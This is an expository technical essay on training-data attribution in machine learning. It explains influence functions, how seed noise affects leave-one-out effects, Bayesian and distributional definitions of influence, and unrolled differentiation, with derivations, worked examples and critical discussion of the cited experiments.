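# Bayesian and distributional approaches to training-data attribution

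## What attribution asks, and why retraining gives no single answer

In machine learning, training-data attribution means estimating how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. These models are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training examples. Attribution starts from something the finished model does and looks for the examples responsible.

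Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a classifier on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They deliberately left only four children in the data, three of whom had returned. The classifier then misjudged many children in the test set. Koh and Liang scored every training record for its influence on one of these errors, and the four children's scores were 30 to 40 times that of the next record. Inspecting the weights had not helped, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

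Behind such scores lies a counterfactual question: how would the model differ if one example had been missing? Write $D$ for the dataset, $D \setminus z$ for the same dataset without the example $z$, and $\theta(D)$ for the weights that training on $D$ produces. A measurement $m$ is any number one can read off a trained model, most often its loss on a single test example, the query. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is then

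$$m(\theta(D \setminus z)) - m(\theta(D)).$$

If $m$ is the query loss, a positive effect means the model does worse without $z$, so $z$ was helping. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) subtracts in this order, while *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.

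### The influence function

Measuring leave-one-out effects directly takes one retraining per example, so a dataset of 50,000 images needs 50,000 retrainings. Statisticians developed a method that avoids this in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning. The method gives an example slightly more or less weight instead of deleting it, and calculates how fast the trained parameters change as that weight changes.

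Suppose that training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on the example $z$, and let $\theta_\varepsilon$ be the new minimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = 0$. With $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, the result is

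$$H \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule carries the change in the weights over to the measurement:

$$m(\theta(D \setminus z)) - m(\theta(D)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

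This is the influence function, which multiplies the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian of the training loss, and the example's gradient. An example scores high if training on it moves the weights in a direction that affects the query. It scores higher still if the loss on the other examples curves little in that direction, because the inverse Hessian is then large.

The approximation can be very good, as a simple example shows. Suppose the model is one number $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z_i)^2$, so that training returns the average of the data. The Hessian is 1, and the formula gives $(\hat\theta - z)/n$ as the change in the average when $z$ is deleted. The true change is $(\hat\theta - z)/(n-1)$, so with 100 data points the estimate is off by one percent.

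The loss for fitting an average has a single minimum, and training finds it. Koh and Liang assume the same in general by requiring a strictly convex loss, which has only one lowest point. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) names this assumption along with a second, that the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction. Deep networks satisfy neither, because their losses have many minima and engineers usually stop training before it settles in one. The Hessian at the stopping point is then often singular or has negative eigenvalues, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small multiple of the identity (damping) so that the inverse exists.

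Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a misconception that the formula applies only to convex losses. The calculus requires only a strict local minimum, and the formula then gives the shift of that minimum. This is correct, but it does not by itself answer the counterfactual question, because a fresh training run may end up at a different minimum. Koh and Liang avoided this problem when they tested a small convolutional network. They reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss, but they obtained the "actual" changes by deleting an example and training for 30,000 more steps from the existing weights, rather than from scratch.

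### Where randomness enters

Training from scratch involves chance at several points. A run begins from random weights, visits the examples in shuffled order, often distorts them at random (flipping an image, say), and may switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). A number called the seed normally fixes all of these choices. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) describe another source of randomness that no seed controls. The software libraries that do the arithmetic on graphics processors do not always return exactly the same result. In one test, the discrepancy in a single operation was 0.003%. Engineers can switch this effect off, but doing so reduces speed by roughly 15%.

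Even a discrepancy of 0.003% can matter. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that when everything else was identical, the weights of two runs on graphics processors diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of their predictions. On ordinary processors, the same runs were identical.

Training seems to amplify small differences, and experiments that vary one source of randomness at a time support this. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares thousands of runs of an image classifier. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.160% when every source varied and 0.158% when only the initial weights did. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has a similar result for a language model with 300 million weights, though from only five runs per condition: the final loss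 varied by 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, by 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and by 0.0072 when only the data order did. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studies an image generator whose training also adds random noise to the images. Varying the noise alone reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation in image quality, the initial weights 67%, and data order 51%. The squares of these figures add up to about 130% of the variance, so the sources do not contribute separate shares. Varying any one of them is enough to change a run's outcome, and holding one fixed reduces the variation less than one might hope.

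Reruns give broadly similar models, and an accuracy that varies by 0.16% is stable. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs of language models in five sizes, describes the training dynamics as highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. Attribution is still difficult because it measures the effect of one example on one query, which is much smaller than a model's overall quality.

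### An effect smaller than the noise

Once training involves chance, the expression $\theta(D)$ no longer stands for a definite set of weights. It stands for a random variable, and a more honest notation is $\theta(D, \xi)$, where $\xi$ collects all the random choices of a run. The retraining distribution is the distribution of $\theta(D, \xi)$, or of a measurement on it, over seeds with the dataset held fixed. The leave-one-out effect becomes a difference between two random draws,

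$$m(\theta(D \setminus z, \xi')) - m(\theta(D, \xi)),$$

and part of that difference has nothing to do with $z$. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, put the point bluntly: differences between seeds are, by definition, not something the training data can explain.

Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that the query loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds and that removing $z$ raises its average by 0.001. If we train one model with $z$ and one without, using independent seeds, the difference between their losses has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.05 \approx 0.071$. If this difference is roughly normally distributed, it has the correct sign only 50.6% of the time.

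Averaging over many runs recovers the effect, but shrinking the standard error to half the size of the effect takes 20,000 runs on each dataset. Using the same seed with and without $z$ reduces this number to the extent that the paired runs stay similar. If their losses have a correlation of 0.9, 2,000 pairs are enough. But training readily amplifies small disturbances, so the runs may not stay that similar.

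Actual experiments have been less difficult than this, partly because they use small datasets, in which each example has more influence. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on 50 of 1,024 training sequences, using GPT-2 small, an early language model. For each of 50 seeds, it required one model trained on everything and 50 models missing one sequence each, all with the same initial weights and data order, for a total of 2,550 training runs to measure 50 effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used independent seeds and a much smaller network. Their predictions had almost no correlation with the outcomes of individual retrainings, but the correlation between predicted and actual average effects approached 90% once they averaged over hundreds of seeds. The effect they found was on the average outcome and did not show in any single pair of runs.

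### Posteriors are a different distribution

Bayesian statistics offers another distribution over weights, and several of the proposals in this field rest on it. It begins with a prior $p(\theta)$, which says how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive, and updates it on the dataset to give the posterior. When the loss is a negative log-probability, as it is for most classifiers and language models, the posterior has the form

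$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)\Big).$$

Weights with a lower training loss get more probability, other things being equal. Removing an example deletes one term from the sum. The formula doesn't include a seed or a training algorithm.

The posterior and the retraining distribution therefore need not agree. In the earlier example of averaging 100 numbers, every retraining returns the same average, so the retraining distribution is a single point. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, because 100 data points leave some doubt about the true value. Deep networks can also show the opposite mismatch, since changing the learning rate or stopping training earlier changes where runs end up but not the posterior.

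Nguyen and colleagues take the last five checkpoints from each of ten training runs and treat the resulting fifty sets of weights as samples from the posterior. There is precedent for this in Bayesian deep learning, and a modified form of gradient descent with added noise does sample from a posterior. But treating the results of ordinary training as posterior samples is an interpretation that needs evidence.

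### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers who want to compare attribution methods need some ground truth, and single-example effects are too expensive to serve. The common substitute is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced. It tests predictions about large changes to the dataset. One draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, typically half of it each, and retrains on every subset. The attribution method predicts each outcome by adding up its scores $\tau_i$ for the examples in the subset, with the sign chosen so that $\tau_i$ is the effect of including example $i$. For one query the LDS is the rank correlation between outcomes and predictions:

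$$\text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}_\xi[m(\theta(S_j, \xi))]\big\}_{j},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}_{j}\Big).$$

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly. Researchers then average over many queries.

Park and colleagues' paper leaves the expectation over $\xi$ out of its definition and treats training as deterministic to keep the notation simple, but its experiments estimate the expectation by training five models on each of 100 subsets and averaging the five. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) writes the expectation into the definition. Practice varies, and the benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, use only one model for each of 50 random halves. Still, the field's standard metric has in effect always tested methods against averages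 over seeds, including methods whose derivation assumes only one possible model.

Vary and colleagues also measured the size of the noise with a noise-to-signal ratio, which divides the variance of a measurement across seeds by the variance that comes from changing the subset. The median ratio over queries was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The medians were much lower for two language models that started from pretrained weights (0.19 and 0.39), possibly because a shared starting point removes much of the randomness in the initial weights.

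The CIFAR-10 figure allows a rough estimate of the effect of a single example. If effects simply add up, the variance across random halves of $n$ examples is about $n/4$ times the variance of the individual effects. With $n = 50{,}000$ and a ratio of 3.43, a typical effect is about half a percent of the standard deviation between seeds. The invented example above used two percent, about four times this estimate. Some effects may be much larger than the typical one, since earlier work that Park and colleagues cite found that a prediction often depends on only a few training examples.

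### What to ask instead

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent work that the quantity one wants to know should be kept separate from the method used to approximate it. Responses to training noise differ first in the quantity they choose. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the retraining distributions with and without an example, and count any difference between them as influence, including a change in spread. The Bayesian influence function requires no retraining and computes a covariance, under a posterior, between the example's loss and the measurement. A third proposal measures how much information about a prediction is lost when the example is removed. Nguyen and colleagues keep the ordinary leave-one-out effect but trust it only where it can be distinguished from the noise. A view opposed to all of these is that people who ask for an attribution are asking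 about one particular model, so attribution should hold the random choices fixed and explain that run. Nguyen and colleagues concede that people use attribution this way in practice, but reply that fixing the original model does not determine which model retraining without the example would have produced.

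## Influence as a change in the distribution of trained models

If every training run returns a different model, a dataset settles only how likely each model is. Removing an example changes those odds, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues define influence as the size of that change. Let $P_D$ be the retraining distribution of a measurement $m$. The distributional influence of an example $z$ is then

$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_D,\, P_{D \setminus z}\big),$$

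where $\Delta$ can be any measure of how much two distributions differ. The choice stays open because there is more than one sensible thing to want. A team that wants a lower loss on average needs to know which examples move the average. A team whose retrained models behave erratically may care more about which examples make the outcome unpredictable.

The definition would be of little use if finding $P_{D \setminus z}$ always took hundreds of retrainings, so most of the paper is about a way to avoid them. The method adjusts each model already trained on $D$ so that together they resemble models trained without $z$. The influence function gives roughly the right adjustment.

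### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

Mean influence is the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds, $\mathbb{E}[m(\theta(D \setminus z, \xi))] - \mathbb{E}[m(\theta(D, \xi))]$. The LDS tests predictions of the same quantity for groups of examples. Variance influence is the variance of $m$ over seeds when training without $z$ minus the variance when training with it.

Wasserstein influence uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which depends on the whole shape of both distributions. When the measurement is a single number, the distance is easy to picture. Train equally many models on each dataset, sort the two lists of measurements, and pair the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on up. With enough models, the root mean square of the gaps approaches the distance. For two normal distributions it reduces to

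$$W_2 = \sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2}.$$

Suppose a measurement's retraining distribution is a standard normal. Removing one example raises the mean by 0.1, while removing a different example leaves the mean unchanged but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. The table also includes a more unusual case, in which the measurement is exactly $-1$ for half the retrained models and exactly $+1$ for the other half.

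| Change to a standard normal | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Runs split evenly between −1 and +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

The example behind the widening has zero mean influence, but its Wasserstein influence is five times that of the example behind the shift. Someone who will train and deploy a single model has reason to prefer the Wasserstein ranking. If the measurement is a loss and anything above 2 counts as a failure, 2.3% of runs fail at the outset, 2.9% after the shift, and 9.1% after the widening. The last row of the table shows why variance alone can't fully replace the mean, since a distribution can change from one hump to two spikes without changing its mean or variance.

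Wasserstein influence has drawbacks of its own. It is a distance, so it has no sign, and a high score doesn't show whether the example was helping or hurting. The influences of separate examples also can't be summed to get their joint influence. If removing one example raises every run's result by 0.1 and removing another lowers every run's result by 0.1, each has an influence of 0.1, but removing both changes nothing.

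Distances are also hard to estimate from few runs. If a model's output follows a standard normal across runs, two batches of fifty runs on identical data have means that differ by about 0.16 on average. The Wasserstein distance between two samples is at least the difference between their means, so fifty retrainings on each side are too few to distinguish an actual shift of 0.1 from sampling error. The shortcut partly avoids this problem because it compares each model with a shifted copy of itself, so both sides share the same random variation. But checking its prediction by retraining with fresh seeds brings back the full sampling error.

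### Unrolled differentiation

The shifts come from unrolled differentiation. The classical influence function estimates how the minimum of the loss moves when an example loses weight. Unrolled differentiation instead estimates how the final weights of the actual training run would have changed if the example had counted for slightly less at each step.

Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, draws a small batch of examples at each step and moves the weights against the batch's average gradient. Let $\eta_t$ be the step size, $B$ the batch size and $S_t$ the batch at step $t$. Now multiply the gradient of $z$ by $1 - \varepsilon$ wherever it occurs, so that $\varepsilon = 0$ is ordinary training and $\varepsilon = 1$ removes $z$ altogether:

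$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B} \sum_{i \in S_t} (1 - \varepsilon\, \mathbb{1}[z_i = z])\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t).$$

Write $r_t$ for the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this the response. Differentiating both sides of the update gives a rule for carrying it forward,

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \mathbb{1}[z \in S_t]\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

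where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the current batch. (The scaling here folds in a factor of $1/n$ that the paper keeps separate.) The response starts at zero, because the initial weights don't depend on the data. Whenever $z$ turns up in a batch, the second term adds the push that $z$ gave the weights, with its sign reversed. At every step, including those without $z$, the first term updates the effect of earlier pushes. In directions where the loss curves upward, later training partly corrects a displacement, so the response shrinks. Where the loss curves downward, the response grows.

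The example of fitting an average, where the Hessian is 1, makes this concrete. Suppose training uses all $n$ examples at every step, with a step size of 0.1, and starts at the average $\hat\theta$. The response after $t$ steps is

$$r_t = (1 - 0.9^t)\, \frac{\hat\theta - z}{n}.$$

It reaches 65% of its final value after 10 steps and 99.5% after 50. The final value exactly equals the influence function's estimate.

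When training ends at step $T$, the predicted weights without $z$ are $\theta_T + r_T$, and the predicted measurement is $m(\theta_T) + \nabla m(\theta_T)^\top r_T$. Repeating this for fifty seeds gives fifty actual measurements and fifty predicted ones. The predicted set is an approximate sample from $P_{D \setminus z}$, and the two sets are enough to compute any of the three kinds of influence.

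How can such shifts predict a change in spread? If every run moved by the same amount, the distribution would slide along without changing shape. But the response depends on the run, because each run visits different weights and ends at different ones. With $\delta$ for a run's predicted shift in the measurement, the change in variance is

$$\text{Var}(m + \delta) - \text{Var}(m) = 2\,\text{Cov}(m, \delta) + \text{Var}(\delta).$$

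The variance rises if runs that were already high tend to move up and runs that were low tend to move down. For instance, when the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, each run could move by half its own value. The covariance term then contributes 1 and the variance of the shifts contributes 0.25, which add up to the 1.25 in the table.

Earlier implementations of unrolled differentiation applied the chain rule backwards over the whole run, which is computationally demanding because it needs Hessians from every step. The forward rule needs only the current response, so memory use does not grow with the length of training. It also replaces the full Hessian with the Hessian's product with one vector, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. But each example or group to be removed needs its own response vector, with as many entries as the model has weights. Ranking 50,000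 images individually therefore requires 50,000 vectors the size of the model, which is practical only for small networks or a short list of candidates.

### What the small experiments found

The basic demonstration uses UCI Concrete, a dataset on the strength of concrete mixtures. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network with three hidden layers of 128 units (about 34,000 weights) for 580 steps each. They chose a random 10% of the training data, used unrolled differentiation to predict the measurements without it, and then retrained without it. The predicted measurements were closer to the retrained ones than the original measurements were, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance. This is a low bar, since using the original measurements amounts to forecasting no change. They used the same network in the leave-one-out test that led them to call such effects "not broken,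 just noisy".

Mean influence and Wasserstein influence can rank training examples differently, as in a synthetic one-dimensional regression problem where the quantity of interest was the model's prediction at one test point. Training example 30 had the largest mean influence because removing it moved the average prediction furthest. Example 31 had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing it moved the average only modestly but sharply widened the spread of predictions, presumably because little else in the data constrained the curve there. A method that averages attribution scores over several models would have ranked example 31 as minor.

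A slightly larger test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network of about 570,000 weights. This test used influence functions instead of unrolled differentiation to find training examples whose removal would change the variance of a measurement but barely change its mean. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes, and the selected examples differed from those with the largest effect on the mean. The paper does not give the number of runs behind the one-dimensional and MNIST comparisons, and variance estimates from few runs are imprecise. With 50 runs, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 20% of its value.

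To check whether such disagreements are rare, Mlodozeniec and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of the training data, each missing 10% of it, trained 50 models on each, and ranked the subsets by each kind of influence. They compared two rankings by adding up how many places each subset moved between them, which gives a maximum of 200. Rankings by Wasserstein influence and by the size of the mean shift differed by only 27.4 places on Concrete and 32.2 on MNIST. Rankings by variance and by mean shift differed by 129.7 places on Concrete and 106.3 on MNIST.

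Two random orderings of 20 items differ by a total of 133 places on average, so the variance ranking on Concrete was essentially unrelated to the mean ranking. Variance may carry separate information about the data, or the variance ranking may be mostly noise, which would produce the same figure. The paper's other results suggest that at least some of the variance ranking is real, because unrolled differentiation predicts it to some extent and could not predict noise. The Wasserstein ranking mostly follows the mean ranking, but the two shared only about half of their most influential subsets.

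### From unrolled differentiation to the influence function

Unrolled differentiation takes too much compute for large models, so the proposal's practical value depends on obtaining the shifts with less compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the response converges to the influence function as training goes on.

The reason is easiest to see when the Hessian $H$ and the example's gradient $g$ no longer change, as they nearly do late in training. The recursion then becomes a geometric series. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the sum in closed form for a damped Hessian, and in the notation used here it is

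$$r_T = \frac{1}{n}\big[I - (I - \eta H)^T\big]\, H^{-1} g.$$

The exponent $T$ is the number of steps. If the steps are small enough and every curvature is positive, the term raised to $T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. This leaves $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g$, the influence function's estimate of how the weights move.

The formula also shows how long this takes. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the response has covered a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ of the distance after $T$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, fifty steps cover about 99.5% of the distance. With $\lambda = 0.001$, fifty steps cover about 0.5%, and reaching 99% takes about 46,000. The formula does not apply when $\lambda = 0$, and the response then either stays where it is or keeps growing.

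Deep networks have many flat or nearly flat directions, so the theorem has to allow for them. It replaces the inverse Hessian with the pseudoinverse $H^+$, which inverts the curvature wherever there is some and returns zero in flat directions. For runs that settle at a local minimum, the response approaches

$$\frac{1}{n} H^+ \nabla L(z, \theta^*) + (\text{a part in the flat directions of } H).$$

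The second part depends on the history of the run and need not converge. The influence function does not capture it. For runs that settle at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, the authors expect the response to diverge.

The proof first replaces training with a continuous-time version, in which the weights move smoothly in a direction that lowers the loss, and shows that the response in that version converges to the influence function. It then uses standard results on stochastic approximation to show that real training, which uses random batches, eventually stays close to the continuous-time path.

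In place of convexity, the theorem has six assumptions:

- The training loss and the example's loss are smooth, with bounded derivatives of the kinds that the proof uses.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that training can still travel any distance but fast enough that the noise from random batches dies out.
- The weights and the response stay bounded throughout training.
- At every local minimum, the gradient of $z$ has no component in the flat directions.
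- Curvatures at the minima are either exactly zero or above some fixed positive number.
- Near the minima, smooth downhill motion converges at a uniform rate and along paths of limited length.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the first three conditions standard and describe the last as the most technically meaningful. They are right that together the conditions are much weaker than strict convexity. The condition on the gradient of $z$ is also less restrictive than it looks. Some flat directions come from symmetries of the network. For example, with a common type of unit, doubling the weights leading into it and halving those leading out changes no predictions, so the loss of $z$ is flat in that direction too. The loss of $z$ is also part of the training loss, so directions that matter to $z$ tend to have some curvature.

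The assumptions about step size, boundedness and curvature are harder to accept. Real training usually stops before the weights settle. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a classifier that separates its training data perfectly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, so the weights need not stay bounded. Weight decay prevents this, but it gives the flat directions only a very small curvature. In the Concrete network this curvature is about 0.00001, and a rough calculation from the paper's settings suggests that the response in those directions would need about 300,000 steps to get most of the way to its limit, while training lasted 580 steps.

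The experiment that tests the theorem suggests that this may matter less than expected. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a smaller Concrete network, with about 4,800 weights, so that they could calculate the Hessian exactly. For 103 test points, they compared the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation with those predicted by influence functions. The correlation rose during training, reaching about 90% towards the end, and was higher for smaller step sizes, as the theory predicts. They also found that very little of each test point's gradient lay in the flat directions, defined as those with curvature below one ten-thousandth of the largest, so although the response in those directions may be wrong, the error hardly changes the measurement.

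This 90% is a correlation between two predictions, so it doesn't measure how well either one matches the outcome of retraining. The theorem concerns a derivative, the effect of counting $z$ slightly less, which can differ from the effect of deleting $z$. For example, if a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and a single training example at 5, training brings the weight to 5 whether the example counts fully or at half strength. The derivative is therefore zero, and so is the influence function, but deleting the example would leave the weight at 0. Large networks that fit every training example exactly have a similar problem. Each example's gradient is zero at the end of training, so the influence function is zero too. Weight decay and early stopping prevent a perfect fit, which probably explains some of the success of influence functions.

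### The best small shift between two Boltzmann distributions

A second theorem leaves the training algorithm aside and assumes a form for the distribution of trained models. Suppose that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution,

$$p_\varepsilon(\theta) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,[R(\theta) - \varepsilon L(z, \theta)]\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 to $1/n$, and at $1/n$ the loss no longer includes $z$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how tightly the distribution concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss, with larger values concentrating it more. With $\beta = n$ and a flat prior, the distribution is the Bayesian posterior. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that the noisy variant of gradient descent that samples from such distributions closely resembles ordinary training.

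Now take models drawn from $p_0$ and move each by a small amount, from $\theta$ to $\theta + \varepsilon r(\theta)$. Which rule $r$ brings them closest to $p_\varepsilon$? The theorem measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another, divided by $\beta$ as $\beta$ goes to infinity. In that limit only the global minima of the loss matter. The part of the divergence that depends on the rule is, to leading order, $\varepsilon^2$ times the average over those minima of

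$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r - r^\top \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

The first term is the rise in training loss from leaving the minimum. The second is the gain from no longer having to fit $z$. In a single direction with curvature $\lambda$ and gradient $g$, the expression is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda r^2 - g r$, which is smallest at $r = g/\lambda$. In general, the best choice is $r = H^+ \nabla L(z, \theta)$, which is again the influence function. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, no other smooth and bounded rule does better.

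The paper assumes that the losses have bounded derivatives, that the loss has a minimum, that curvatures at the global minima are either zero or positive and bounded away from zero, that the distributions are well defined, and that $z$ has the same loss at every global minimum. It describes its demands on the loss as minimal, but the condition on $z$ is strong. It excludes examples that some of the best models fit well and others fit badly, and such examples plausibly have a large effect on the spread between runs. The condition holds automatically in a network that fits every example exactly, but the gradient of the loss on $z$ is then zero, and so is the optimal shift.

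Low temperature is also a strong assumption. It places every model at a global minimum and hides any change in the posterior's width. In the example of averaging 100 numbers, deleting one moves the centre of the posterior and widens it by about half a percent. The influence function gives the move almost exactly but predicts no change in width. The theorem divides the total error by $\beta$, and the error from a wrong width does not grow with $\beta$, so it vanishes at low temperature. Influence functions can still predict a change in the spread between runs at different minima, since each run gets its own shift, but the theorem does not justify using them to predict a change in width within one minimum.

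Finally, even the best small shift of the weights may be a poor approximation to the effect of removing $z$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the mismatch vanishes to order $\varepsilon^2$ only if $\nabla L(z)^\top H^+ \nabla L(z)$ is the same at all global minima. Otherwise, removing $z$ makes some minima more probable than others, and no small shift of the weights can reproduce that change.

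### Scoring predictions about distributions

The ordinary LDS tests only means, but a method meant to predict distributions should be tested on distributions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a distributional LDS. For each random subset of the data, one computes the true distributional influence of the missing examples from retrained models and the predicted influence from shifted models, then takes the rank correlation between the two across subsets. With mean influence, this is the ordinary LDS. With Wasserstein influence, one cannot add up the scores of single examples, because distances don't add. Instead, one adds the examples' responses, shifts the models by the total, and then measures the distance.

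They tested this with the 20 subsets and 50 seeds already described. Only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance to any useful degree. Influence functions did poorly on both datasets, although they had succeeded in finding high-variance examples on MNIST. This may be because the MNIST test looked for extreme cases, while random subsets differ much less from one another. Still, the poor results on random subsets are a reason for caution about using influence functions to control the variance of retraining.

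The Wasserstein version also separated methods that tie on the ordinary LDS. For example, using the full Hessian instead of ignoring the interactions between layers made a difference only under the Wasserstein version. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of the Hessian that splits each layer's curvature into two smaller factors, tends to get the overall scale of the predicted changes very wrong. The ordinary LDS can't detect this, because multiplying all predictions by ten leaves their order unchanged. But the predicted change in variance contains both $\delta$ and $\delta^2$, so a wrong scale can reorder the subsets. EK-FAC was therefore rescaled so that applying the Hessian and then the approximate inverse returns training gradients to roughly their original size. This improved the scores only slightly, but without it the predicted distributions did not look reasonable.

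They recommend the Wasserstein version as the new default and say that it requires virtually no extra computation. That is true for someone who already has 50 models per subset, but most researchers have five or fewer, and estimating a distribution's shape takes far more runs than estimating its mean. Vary and colleagues, whose senior author also worked on the distributional proposal, have since reduced the number of runs needed for the ordinary score. Noise between seeds is independent of the attribution method's predictions, so with $R$ seeds per subset and a noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$, it multiplies the measured correlation by $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, with a ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would get a correlation of about 0.77 with five seeds and 0.48 with one. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. Vary and colleagues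 offer no such correction for Wasserstein or variance influence.

Seed noise of this kind may also explain part of a finding in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). LDS values varied substantially between seeds, although the two methods being compared agreed within each seed. The paper's explanation was that either the LDS is a poor measure or influence functions miss some of the effect of single examples.

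### Evidence from larger models

Networks with a few thousand weights, trained for 580 steps, may reveal little about the models people use, but the paper also has two larger experiments. In one, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten Swin transformers, a type of image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and tried to improve them by removing 5,000 images. They compared removing a different list of images for each seed, based on that model's own influence scores, with removing the same images for all ten models, based on their average scores. Both methods beat training on all the images, and the shared list gave the larger average improvement in accuracy and validation loss.

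They argue that if influence functions correctly predicted what happens to a given seed, each model's own list should do at least as well as a shared one. They think it does worse because removing images changes which examples appear in which batch, even when the seed is fixed, and training can amplify that change until the run produces a different model. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of averaging. The shared list averages ten noisy estimates, so it is more accurate than a list based on one, and it could do better even if a seed's own effects were perfectly predictable. A fairer comparison would give the fixed-seed method an equally precise estimate.

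The other experiment used a latent diffusion model, a kind of image generator, trained on a collection of artworks with five seeds. The most influential artworks for a generated image differed depending on whether they were ranked by mean influence, Wasserstein influence, or one model's scores. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible for such a model, but it does not show which ranking is right, because the five models were trained only on the full dataset.

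Later work has tested parts of the idea on language models. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) bears on the assumption that removing one example moves a model slightly without sending it to a different minimum. It describes 32 pre-training runs, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, a 194-token passage replaced one of the 256 rows in a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536, and everything else stayed bit-for-bit identical. The difference in weights grew during training, and by the end the distance between the altered and unaltered runs was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. But the barrier between the altered and unaltered runs, the rise in loss along a straight line from one set of weights to the other, was only 3% of the barrier between seeds, so the passage had moved the model within one basin of the loss.

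This is encouraging for any method that predicts local shifts, and it weakens the argument that training runs with a fixed seed end up at different optima. It is less encouraging for the accuracy of first-order estimates, because their derivation assumes a tiny displacement. This one is nearly half as large as the displacement between seeds, even if most of it doesn't affect the model's behavior. Swapping a row also leaves the rest of the batches unchanged, whereas deleting an example can shift all the later batches.

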